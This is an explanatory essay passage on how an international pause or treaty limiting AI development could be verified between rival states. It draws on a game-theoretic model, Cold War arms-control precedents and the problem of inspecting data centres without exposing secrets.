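Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the KU Leuven model, concedes that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if it would benefit both states. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is set at 0.5, which is low enough for both states to race. A state that secretly races while its rival pauses gets an average payoff of 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 from a joint pause. But if the rival notices at once and races too, both get only 0.35. With fast and reliable detection, neither state would gain by cheating, and a pause could last even between rivals with little fear of a catastrophe.

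Past arms agreements covered what each side could observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were much harder to detect from a distance. Amodei's essay compares a speed limit on AI improving itself to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited nuclear missiles. But satellites could count missile launchers, as The New Indian Express points out, whereas a data centre training its next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

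The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on the size of training runs and on dangerous research. Verification is central to it because the two sides don't trust each other. Inspectors could find large data centres because they need enormous amounts of electricity and specialised chips, but a few researchers with a better training method would be much harder to find. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had previously required nine times as much computation, so the limit would have to keep falling.

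Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating can also see valuable secrets, so a government might refuse them even if it intended to keep its promise. Its rival couldn't tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding a violation. The two governments could begin with the largest data centres, where inspectors could count the chips and check how long they were running without seeing the model's code. That would leave smaller projects unchecked, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests for later negotiations.
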